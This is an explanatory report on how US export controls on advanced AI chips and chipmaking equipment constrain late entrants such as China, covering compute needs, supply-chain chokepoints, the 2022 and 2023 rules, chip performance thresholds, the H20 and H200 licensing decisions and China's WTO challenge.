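# Export Controls on Advanced Chips and Chipmaking Tools as a Constraint on Late Entrants in AI

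## What training a frontier model requires and who supplies it

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to advanced AI chips, the processors that do the calculations for AI, and to the machines that make those chips. The controls most affect late entrants, meaning countries, or firms based in them, that started building the most capable AI models after the leaders and rely on suppliers they do not control. China is the main case, but the Gulf states, Southeast Asia, India and Europe also import their AI chips.

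A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable when it is released. To train one, a developer runs a huge amount of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, correcting the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the network's predictions. A late entrant therefore needs data, people who know how to run the process, electricity, and computing power, known as compute. In practice, compute means tens of thousands of AI chips, each with its own fast memory, connected in a cluster that works as a single machine.

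### How many chips, for how long

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and 246 million H100-hours. An H100-hour is one hour of work by one H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI also estimates that the run used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost about $490 million. These figures could be off by a fair margin because Epoch AI derived them from known details of the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up.

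A month has about 730 hours, so 246 million H100-hours come to roughly 337,000 chip-months. A developer would need 3.4 months with 100,000 H100s, about seven weeks with 200,000, and nearly three years with 10,000.

Training a model of Grok 4's size on 10,000 H100s would take about three years, which is too long to be useful. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the leaders would be using about ninety times as much compute by the time the run finished. Epoch AI also gives economic reasons to expect that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Training that model within nine months would require at least about 37,000 H100s running day and night.

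Developers have only three ways to increase training compute. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an Epoch AI analysis that credits about 40% of the growth to more chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer runs. Export controls restrict the number and quality of chips. A late entrant can still train for longer, but only up to the nine-month limit, which Epoch AI expects frontier developers to reach around 2027.

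The division ignores the time that chips in a cluster spend idle, waiting for data from their memory or from other chips. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, 246 million hours would yield nearly 9 × 10²⁶ operations, so if both of Epoch AI's estimates hold, Grok 4's chips averaged a little under 60% of their peak. A cluster therefore needs fast links as well as fast processors. Nvidia's NVLink moves up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip, compared with 64 for the common PCIe 4.0 standard.

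Developers own chips of many generations and makes, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI both divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Using 16-bit speeds instead, Nvidia's newer B200 is worth about 2.3 H100s, and the Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, about 0.76. The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, and chips fall short of their specifications by different margins. In tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance.

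By this measure the leaders have moved well past Grok 4. In August 2026 Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated that one data center in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, enough in principle to repeat the Grok 4 run in nine days. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that an undisclosed run, "probably Mythos 5" from the American developer Anthropic, took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would take almost nine months on 100,000 H100s. Developers also need chips for more than training a single model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier.

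For a state or a large company, money is a smaller obstacle than these numbers suggest. The $490 million for Grok 4 comes to about $2 per chip-hour. Buying the cluster costs far more. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the H100's release price as $34,000, so 100,000 of them would cost $3.4 billion, not including servers, buildings or power. Several late entrants could raise that much, but they have trouble finding someone who will sell to them.

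### Why compute is the easiest input to deny

Anyone can copy a collection of text, and researchers publish many of their methods. US export law exempts published information and the results of fundamental research. A firm can hire experienced people or train its own, and a country can generate electricity at home. Chips, however, are physical objects that few firms can make.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes three properties that make compute practical to govern. Compute is detectable because training runs need physical facilities that draw a lot of power, excludable because governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips, and quantifiable because a count of operations gives a rough measure of what a model can do.

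Detection works well for large data centers. Epoch AI traces the growth of Colossus 2 from satellite and drone pictures, company disclosures and a model that estimates power from the cooling equipment. The site has 946 megawatts of computing power supply, compared with the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego draws on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A crate of chips is much harder to find. As Ansari points out, a control on sales does not by itself let officials check where a chip goes afterwards, notice a detour through a third country, or stop a restricted buyer from renting equivalent chips over a network. Controls are therefore most effective at excluding buyers before the sale, and how effective they are at that stage depends on the number of sellers.

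### One chip, from design software to data center

An Nvidia chip starts as code in which engineers describe what the circuit should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the code into a layout. According to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), a modern flagship chip has 50 to 200 billion transistors, and a design for a current 3-nanometer manufacturing process must satisfy more than 25,000 rules, which is far too much to handle by hand. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA sell most of this software. Customers rarely switch because the design steps run in sequence, so a firm that changes one tool must redo every later step, and because chip manufacturers require particular checking programs before they accept a design.

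Software also ties customers to Nvidia. Programmers run AI work on its chips through CUDA, a toolkit Nvidia has refined for more than fifteen years. Huawei introduced a counterpart, CANN, in 2019, and Blablová and Rahman report that developers find it unstable and poorly documented.

Nvidia designs its chips and sends the designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For advanced AI chips, that foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. Google, Amazon and AMD also use TSMC for their AI chips, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to one of these American rivals still depends on the same factories. TSMC's 5/4-nanometer and 3-nanometer lines are fully booked, which TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributes to demand for AI processors.

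TSMC prints the circuit onto silicon with light, a step called lithography. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that ASML shipped 48 of them in 2025 and that a current model costs roughly $180 million. Even on an advanced chip, most layers are still printed with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can also make fairly advanced chips at a higher cost. A chip plant also needs many other machines. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron, and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA as the five largest equipment makers.

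The processor gets its data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside it. HBM is the most expensive part of an AI chip and, according to Epoch AI, was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) shows Samsung's share of the HBM market rising from 15% to 33% in a year, mostly at the expense of SK hynix, and lists no fourth maker. In DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM, the Chinese company CXMT rose from 4% to 10% over the same period.

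TSMC then joins processor and memory on a common base, a step called advanced packaging, and the package goes onto a circuit board. Epoch AI estimates that the parts and assembly up to this point cost four chip designers about $53 billion in 2025. Server makers add ordinary processors, storage and network equipment. A standard Nvidia server holds eight AI chips. A data center combines thousands of servers with cooling and a power supply, and a handful of American companies own most of these data centers.

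The latest counts give these shares at each narrow point:

| Step | Suppliers and share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA: over 85% together | 2026 | Kundojjala and colleagues |
| AI chip design | Nvidia: over 66% of AI computing capacity in use | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Foundry revenue, all chips | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC (China) 5.4% | Q2 2026 | TrendForce |
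| Lithography | ASML: all EUV machines, about 83% of lithography overall | 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Ownership of AI compute | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle: about 71% together | Q4 2025 | Epoch AI |

The foundry figure understates TSMC's hold on AI, because it includes the simpler chips that many other plants can make.

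### The vocabulary of export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine when goods, software and technology need a license to leave the United States or to pass from one foreign country to another. The EAR cover everything of US origin and some goods that foreign companies make with American technology, but most covered goods are ordinary products that need no license for most buyers.

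Whether a sale needs a license depends on the item, the recipient and the intended use. BIS lists sensitive items by code on the Commerce Control List, where advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. Its Entity List names foreign organizations that may not receive specified items without a license. The list began in 1997 with organizations involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction, and grew from about 200 names in 2007 to almost 1,400 by late 2020. BIS added Huawei in May 2019. Americans may still buy from a listed company. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended that rule after talks with China. The suspension now runs until January 10, 2027.

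A license requirement still allows exports that BIS approves. BIS announces in advance how it will review applications, normally refusing them under a presumption of denial but leaving the outcome open under case-by-case review. Officials can therefore tighten or loosen a control substantially by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled goods.

### The chokepoint argument

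When a buyer has no other seller to turn to, the seller, or a government with authority over the seller, can cut the buyer off. The best-known version of this idea comes from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argue that global economic networks concentrate power in a few central nodes. States with authority over a node can use it to gather information or to deny adversaries access, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect". They tested the argument on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments.

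The chip supply chain has several such nodes, but Washington has direct authority over only some of them. Nvidia, Micron, Synopsys, Cadence and three of the five big equipment makers are American. ASML, TSMC, SK hynix and Samsung are foreign, so the United States can block their sales only with the help of allied governments or by claiming legal authority over goods made abroad with American technology.

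Chips also differ from bank messages in that they last. A bank cut off from SWIFT is affected at once, while a company that can no longer buy AI chips keeps the ones it has. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A cutoff therefore takes effect over years, as the buyer's chips age, and a buyer who expects it can stockpile.

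Those years give the buyer time to look for substitutes, and Farrell and Newman point to the potential overuse of these tools and to the responses of targeted states. A substitute is worth having when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the buyer's estimate of the chance that its supplier will cut it off, *L* is the loss if that happens, and *C* is the extra expense of the substitute plus the loss from using worse chips. While trade is free, *p* is close to zero and few buyers will pay for an inferior product. A refusal to sell, or a credible threat of one, pushes *p* toward 1.

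A stronger incentive does not guarantee a substitute, because the buyer must replace every step that the controls close. A gap in design software, manufacturing or memory is enough to stop production. Huawei has partly succeeded. After US controls restricted its access to TSMC, it turned to a separate manufacturing chain, and its Ascend series made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Lifting a control does not return *p* to its earlier value, since a buyer who has lost a supplier once has good reason to expect that it could happen again.

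## What the October 2022 rules did

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved from restricting individual Chinese companies to requiring licenses for exports of advanced chips, and the means of making them, to all of China. It used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS cited the urgent need to counter China's actions as a reason for skipping the usual notice period (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022). The controls on chipmaking equipment applied immediately, the limits on Americans' work for Chinese chip plants on October 12, and the controls on chips and supercomputers on October 21.

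### Earlier controls on single companies

When BIS added Huawei to the Entity List, it cited the company's evasion of sanctions on Iran. In August 2020 it tightened the restriction to cover chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. In December 2020 it listed the Chinese foundry SMIC for supporting China's military modernization. The Trump administration also pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to China. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a 2023 note in the *American Journal of International Law*, calls these efforts "scattershot" and describes the comprehensive approach of October 2022 as new.

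In late August 2022 the US government told Nvidia and AMD that it was restricting sales of their high-end processors to China. Such a notice binds only the company that receives it, so another firm with a similar chip could still sell it there. The October rule set a published limit that applied to every seller.

### The reasons BIS gave

BIS gave China's military modernization as its first reason for the rules. It said China was using AI and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said China was also using them to design hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons, since modeling a nuclear explosion takes enormous amounts of computation. BIS added that China used AI surveillance tools to track its citizens without regard for basic human rights.

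All of these are things a state does, but many of the buyers are ordinary companies. BIS linked the two by citing military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between the defense sector and civilian research and industry. Existing controls mostly depended on the seller knowing that a product would serve a forbidden purpose. BIS argued that military-civil fusion makes this harder to know, which weakens controls that rely on it.

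### What needed a license

BIS estimated how many extra license applications each part of the rule would bring:

| Control | What needs a license | In force, 2022 | Extra applications a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computers | Chips above set limits (3A090) and computers containing them (4A090), if bound for China | October 21 | 1,600 |
| Supercomputers | Lesser chips and computers, if meant for a supercomputer in China | October 21 | 5 |
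| Deposition tools | Machines that lay down certain very thin metal layers (3B090) | October 7 | 50 |
| Chip plants | Any item under the EAR, if meant for an advanced plant in China | October 7 | 25 |
| US persons | Americans' help to such plants with items outside the EAR | October 12 | 5 |

By volume, BIS mainly restricted chip sales. The controls on tools and plants involve few transactions, but they affect whether China can make its own substitutes.

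A chip fell under 3A090 if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. BIS has since revised those limits. The test applied regardless of the chip's brand or intended use, so it covered general-purpose Nvidia processors and custom AI chips alike. BIS also applied the license requirement to chips that met the limits but fell under another code, for instance because they included encryption. Owners in China could keep chips they had already lawfully bought, and sellers could still repair them and update their software.

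The supercomputer control deals with buyers who might build a powerful machine from many weaker chips. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a million billion operations a second, and the volume is roughly that of 400 equipment racks. A seller who knows that a listed chip will go into such a machine in China needs a license even if the chip is well below the 3A090 limits, and no exception applies, even for replacement parts.

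For chip plants, known as fabs, the control depends on what the plant makes. It applies to any plant in China that produces at least one of the following:

- logic chips, which do calculations, at the 16/14-nanometer generation or finer, or with non-planar transistors, whose channels rise above the chip's surface;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (half the distance between neighboring lines) of 18 nanometers or less;
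- NAND flash, which stores data without power, with 128 or more stacked layers.

The logic threshold is several generations older than the 5/4-nanometer and 3-nanometer lines on which TSMC makes AI chips. Once a plant crosses any threshold, sellers need a license to supply it with anything covered by the EAR, including ordinary goods that normally need none and goods for the plant's older products. A seller who cannot find out what a plant makes needs a license to supply it with chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. BIS also required licenses for items that a firm in China would use to develop or build chipmaking equipment, so Chinese toolmakers could not freely import parts to build replacements for the machines their customers could no longer buy.

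BIS reviews most of these applications under a presumption of denial. The main exception is for plants in China whose owners are based in the United States or in countries that BIS groups as close partners. BIS decides those cases individually, considering the level of technology, the plant's customers and its compliance plans. The Commerce Department soon gave TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix one-year licenses for their operations in China. The exception covers only chipmaking items, so an American company seeking advanced AI chips for its own data center in China would still face a presumption of denial. Until April 7, 2023, a temporary license also let companies from most other countries assemble and test controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere.

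### The foreign direct product rule, step by step

A chip made in Taiwan and shipped to China never enters the United States, so an ordinary export rule would not cover it. The foreign direct product rule brings it under the EAR if American technology or equipment went into making it. For example, the rule would cover an AI chip above the 3A090 limits that a Shanghai company designs with American software and hires a foundry in Taiwan to make.

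1. The company has to send its design to Taiwan. The design is a direct product of American software, it serves to produce a controlled chip, and its developer is based in China. Together these facts bring the design under the EAR, and the company needs a license to send it out of China.
2. The foundry should ask whether the company got that license. If not, US rules forbid anyone to do anything further with the design.
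3. The foundry makes the chip with many machines. The chip comes under the EAR if the plant, or a major piece of equipment in it, is itself a direct product of listed American technology. This holds even if the machine was built outside the United States.
4. The foundry knows that the chip, or a computer containing it, will go to China. Shipping it there therefore needs a license too, which BIS will normally refuse.

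The license requirement for the design applies even if the finished chips would go to a data center in a third country. BIS justified the requirement by citing past cases in which chips designed by Chinese firms ended up supporting the Chinese military.

The rule reaches nearly every advanced foundry because its list of relevant American technology is long and includes categories that otherwise need a license only for destinations such as Iran and North Korea. *The United States Announces Export Controls* concludes that all high-end chips made anywhere have some connection to the United States. BIS could therefore use the chokepoint in Taiwan without action by the Taiwanese government. Foundries have a strong reason to comply because they depend on American machines and software to stay in business.

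For 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, BIS dropped the performance test, so a foreign factory that uses listed American technology needs a license to supply them with even a modest chip. The 28 include seven national supercomputing centers, four universities, the chip designers Phytium and Hygon, and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States, so conventional controls would not effectively limit the American contribution to these organizations' computing.

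### The limit on US persons

The foreign direct product rule does not cover a machine that a foreign company makes without any listed American technology. BIS partly closed this gap by regulating US persons, which the EAR defines to include American companies, citizens and permanent residents. After October 12, 2022, they needed a license to ship any item to a Chinese plant above the thresholds, to arrange such a shipment, or to service equipment there, even if the item was outside the EAR.

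BIS based this restriction on an older power over Americans who support foreign weapons programs. US law directs it to control help with nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, but those controls generally applied only to people who knew what they were contributing to. In October 2022, BIS informed the public that work on advanced chip production in China could contribute to such weapons, and so needed a license whether or not the person knew the final use. This extends the original idea a long way, because a technician who repairs an etching machine is several steps removed from a warhead, and the plant may sell most of its chips to phone makers.

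The rule does not bar Americans from working for Chinese chip companies, but an engineer or manager at an advanced plant can hardly avoid restricted activities such as servicing machines or arranging deliveries. Many American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other work within weeks, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls*, and the memory maker YMTC asked core American staff to leave. Unlike a license requirement on a machine, this control took away know-how that Chinese firms already had on staff.

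### Whether the target was the military or Chinese AI

Officials mostly described the rules' target as military. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's accompanying press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the agency's task was to keep sensitive technologies with military applications away from China's military, intelligence and security services.

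Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser had described a wider goal in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He said the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors, but for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Under a sliding scale, the best chip that China may buy improves as American chips improve. BIS instead wrote fixed numerical limits into the October rule, so the gap between what China and others may buy would grow each year unless BIS changed them.

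Several features of the rule fit the wider goal. The chip control applies by destination, so a hospital or a video-game company in China needs the same license as a missile laboratory and faces the same presumption of denial. The control on chip plants covers commercial memory as well as processors. BIS wrote that the ability to make such chips within China would be contrary to American interests, whoever used them. Inquirer Business' *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* (2022) likewise describes the regulations as "aimed at kneecapping China's semiconductor industry".

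The best defense of the narrower reading is that BIS could not check who was using the chips. If inspectors cannot tell a civilian data center from a military one, only a control on both reliably stops the military. BIS officials visit foreign buyers to confirm that goods are where they should be, but they need the host government's cooperation. On the same day as the chip rule, BIS announced that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, it would put the buyer on its Unverified List, and after about 60 more days it could move the buyer to the Entity List. It immediately added 31 organizations to the Unverified List.

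That argument explains the rule's breadth, but not everything in it. BIS was willing to judge foreign-owned chip plants in China individually, and it could have done the same for foreign-owned data centers but did not. Weapons also do not always need advanced chips. Sullivan remarked that sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and chips that simple fall below the rule's limits. The controlled chips matter more for simulation, intelligence analysis and AI, which both militaries and companies use.

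The October 2022 rules had a stated military purpose, but they restricted China's advanced computing as a whole. American officials saw no contradiction, because US export control law treats leadership in science and technology as a national security interest in its own right. The rules will seem far too broad to someone who thinks only direct military use can justify such controls, but someone who expects AI to decide military power in general will see little difference between restricting China's military and restricting its computing.

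### China's case against the rules

China's Commerce Ministry called the controls "technological bullying". President Xi Jinping told President Biden in Bali that November that a technology war and forced decoupling went against market principles and undermined trade rules. China opened case DS615 at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on December 12, 2022.

*Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) describes China's complaint that the United States restricts civilian goods to weaken other countries' technology and preserve its own edge, while calling this national security. As evidence, China quotes a US statute that names leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing as an objective. China also points out that the US control list covers about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international agreements, and that the foreign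 direct product rule compels other countries to join in. It has amended the complaint three times, most recently in January 2025.

The legal claims rest mainly on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's treaty on trade in goods:

- Article I requires a member to give every other member the same advantages in its export rules, while the October rule treats exports to China worse than exports elsewhere.
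- Article XI forbids most restrictions on exports.
- Article X requires members to publish trade rules promptly. China says that the United States told certain chip companies to apply for licenses before it had officially published the requirement.

China adds claims under the agreements on investment, patents and services. The services claim targets the limit on US persons.

The United States agreed to talks but denied that the WTO could rule on the matter. It argued that national security issues are political and that each country decides for itself which measures its security requires, citing the exception for essential security interests in GATT Article XXI.

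Few past cases help settle the question. In 1949 Czechoslovakia challenged American export licensing that favored Western Europe. It lost by 17 votes to 1 because the other members relied on the security exception, without deciding whether the licenses broke Article I. South Korea brought a similar complaint against Japan in 2019 and withdrew it in 2023. When the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's export limits on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum, they did not invoke Article I. Jaffe takes this as a sign that governments consider it a weak tool against export controls.

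Jaffe still considers both the violation and the American defense surprisingly close calls, and expects a ruling either way to push one of the world's two largest economies further from the WTO. Neither government has much reason to hurry. As of April 2026, no panel of judges had taken up the case, and the US Trade Representative's page on the dispute, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending.

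## Which chips may be sold to China

After BIS set limits on AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia built chips that fell just below them, and BIS changed the limits a year later. The published limits have mattered less since 2025, because the US government has required licenses for a chip below them and approved sales of chips far above them.

### How BIS scores a chip

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, a step called a multiply-accumulate. Chips do this faster with shorter numbers, so a count of steps per second means little without the length of the numbers. BIS combines the two in a score, total processing performance (TPP):

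*TPP* = 2 × *M* × *b*

Here *M* is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulates a second and *b* is the length of the numbers in bits. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip's score varies with number length, its highest score applies, and speedups from skipping zeros in the data do not count (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

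The H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so its TPP is the same.

Since 2023 BIS has also used a second measure, in which *A* is the area of the chip's silicon die in square millimeters:

*Performance density* = *TPP* ÷ *A*

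The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of 19.4.

### The 2022 test and the chips that passed it

Under the 2022 test, a chip needed a license if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, had a TPP of 4,992, just over the first limit, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The H100 was far above both limits.

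Because a chip had to reach both limits to be controlled, a designer could escape the control by lowering either one. Nvidia lowered the transfer rate. It sold China the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800, an H100 with its links slowed from 900 to 400. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the processors as basically identical to the originals, except that Nvidia also cut the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need and AI hardly uses. Chinese buyers could therefore still get the H100's full speed on AI arithmetic.

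Slow links between chips hamper training, but programmers can reduce how much data has to move. DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s using methods that made up for much of the lost bandwidth. For a skilled developer, the 2022 limit took up engineering time more than it reduced computing power.

### The 2023 test

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) removed the old test from 3A090 and put two simpler paragraphs in its place, effective November 17. The transfer rate no longer counted. According to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, one aim was to stop designers from selling products engineered to fall just under the limits. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the cut-offs:

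- Paragraph a covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.
- Paragraph b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

BIS also created an exception for certain chips. The seller notifies the government, which decides within 25 days whether the sale to China may go ahead or needs a license (National Law Review, 2023).

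The density limit stops designers from avoiding the main limit by dividing one powerful chip into several weaker ones. A quarter of an H100 die would have a TPP of 3,956, below the main limit of 4,800, and four of them side by side could do the work of the whole. But each quarter would still have a density of 19.4, so it would need a license. At that density, a chip would escape both limits only if its TPP were below 1,600, about a tenth of an H100's. A buyer would then need about ten small chips, with fast links among them, to replace one H100.

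The table applies both tests to six Nvidia chips. The TPP and density figures follow from the formulas and Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | License | License |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | No license | License |
| H100 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | License | License |
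| H800 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | No license | License |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | No license | No license |
| H200 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | License | License |

The 2023 test ended license-free sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a die as large as the H100's but only 15% of its speed. That is nearly the highest speed the rule allowed for a chip of that size. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. At that score its density must be below 3.2, and it is 2.9. Above 2,400, the density would have to be below 1.6, which requires a die of more than 1,500 square millimeters, nearly twice the size of the H20's.

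The 2023 test ignores link speed and memory speed, so Nvidia had no reason to limit them on the H20. The chip has the H100's full link speed, and its memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explains that memory speed usually limits inference (running a trained model), while arithmetic speed usually limits training. The 2023 test therefore held back Chinese training much more than Chinese inference. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* calls the H20 massively successful in China, even though the H100 can be up to 6.69 times as fast.

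### A license for the H20, and then its sale

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was still below every published limit. Nvidia said the government's stated concern was that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The requirement also covered AMD's comparable MI308.

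The concern had some basis. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, later pointed to reports that the Chinese company Tencent had trained a large model on H20s. He estimated that this took more than 200 petaflops, enough for the cluster to count as a supercomputer under the US definition. Officials would have had to discover such a cluster after the sale, as with any control on how buyers use weaker chips.

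By July the government had changed its mind. Nvidia and AMD announced that officials had promised to approve their license applications (Hawkins 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). American officials had insisted throughout the spring trade talks with China that the H20 was not up for discussion, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". The government had also lifted new controls on chip design software in return for Chinese exports of rare-earth minerals.

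In August 2025 the two companies agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the legal basis for the payment was unclear, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* suggests that Congress may want to examine the government's authority to take the money. It also reports former officials' broader objection that earlier administrations had refused to bargain with China over national security controls, while this agreement traded them for revenue and trade concessions. Chinese regulators soon discouraged purchases of the H20, so the agreement had little time to bring in money.

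### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the government collecting 25%. The H200 has the H100's processor with larger and faster memory, and its total processing performance (TPP) is 3.3 times the 4,800 limit. The offer did not include Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia had asked to sell those in China too, but the administration never gave permission, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

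The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on January 15, 2026. BIS now reviews license applications case by case, rather than with a presumption of denial, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The same chips still need a license. BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X is closer to the limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second.

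To qualify for case-by-case review, an applicant must accept several conditions:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States. The applicant must certify that exports will not delay any American order, and that they will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
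- The buyer may not be a military user. It must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test the chips there before export, though it may test a sample of each batch.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, as do chips bound for a Chinese company's data center in a third country. Under the rules as written, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in China than for one in Malaysia.

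Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they must enter the United States for the required testing before they go to China. The government collects its 25% there as an import tariff, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. This is probably easier to defend legally than the H20 payments were, since a tariff applies to goods entering the country.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

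Licensing records are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the applications for Nvidia and AMD chips. The applications requested 3.4 million chips in total (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Of these, 879,868, or about 26%, were approved between December 2025 and May 2026 (Mathur, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, 2026).

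Press reports on the records give these approvals for the best-known buyers, in rounded figures:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none reported | 75,000 |
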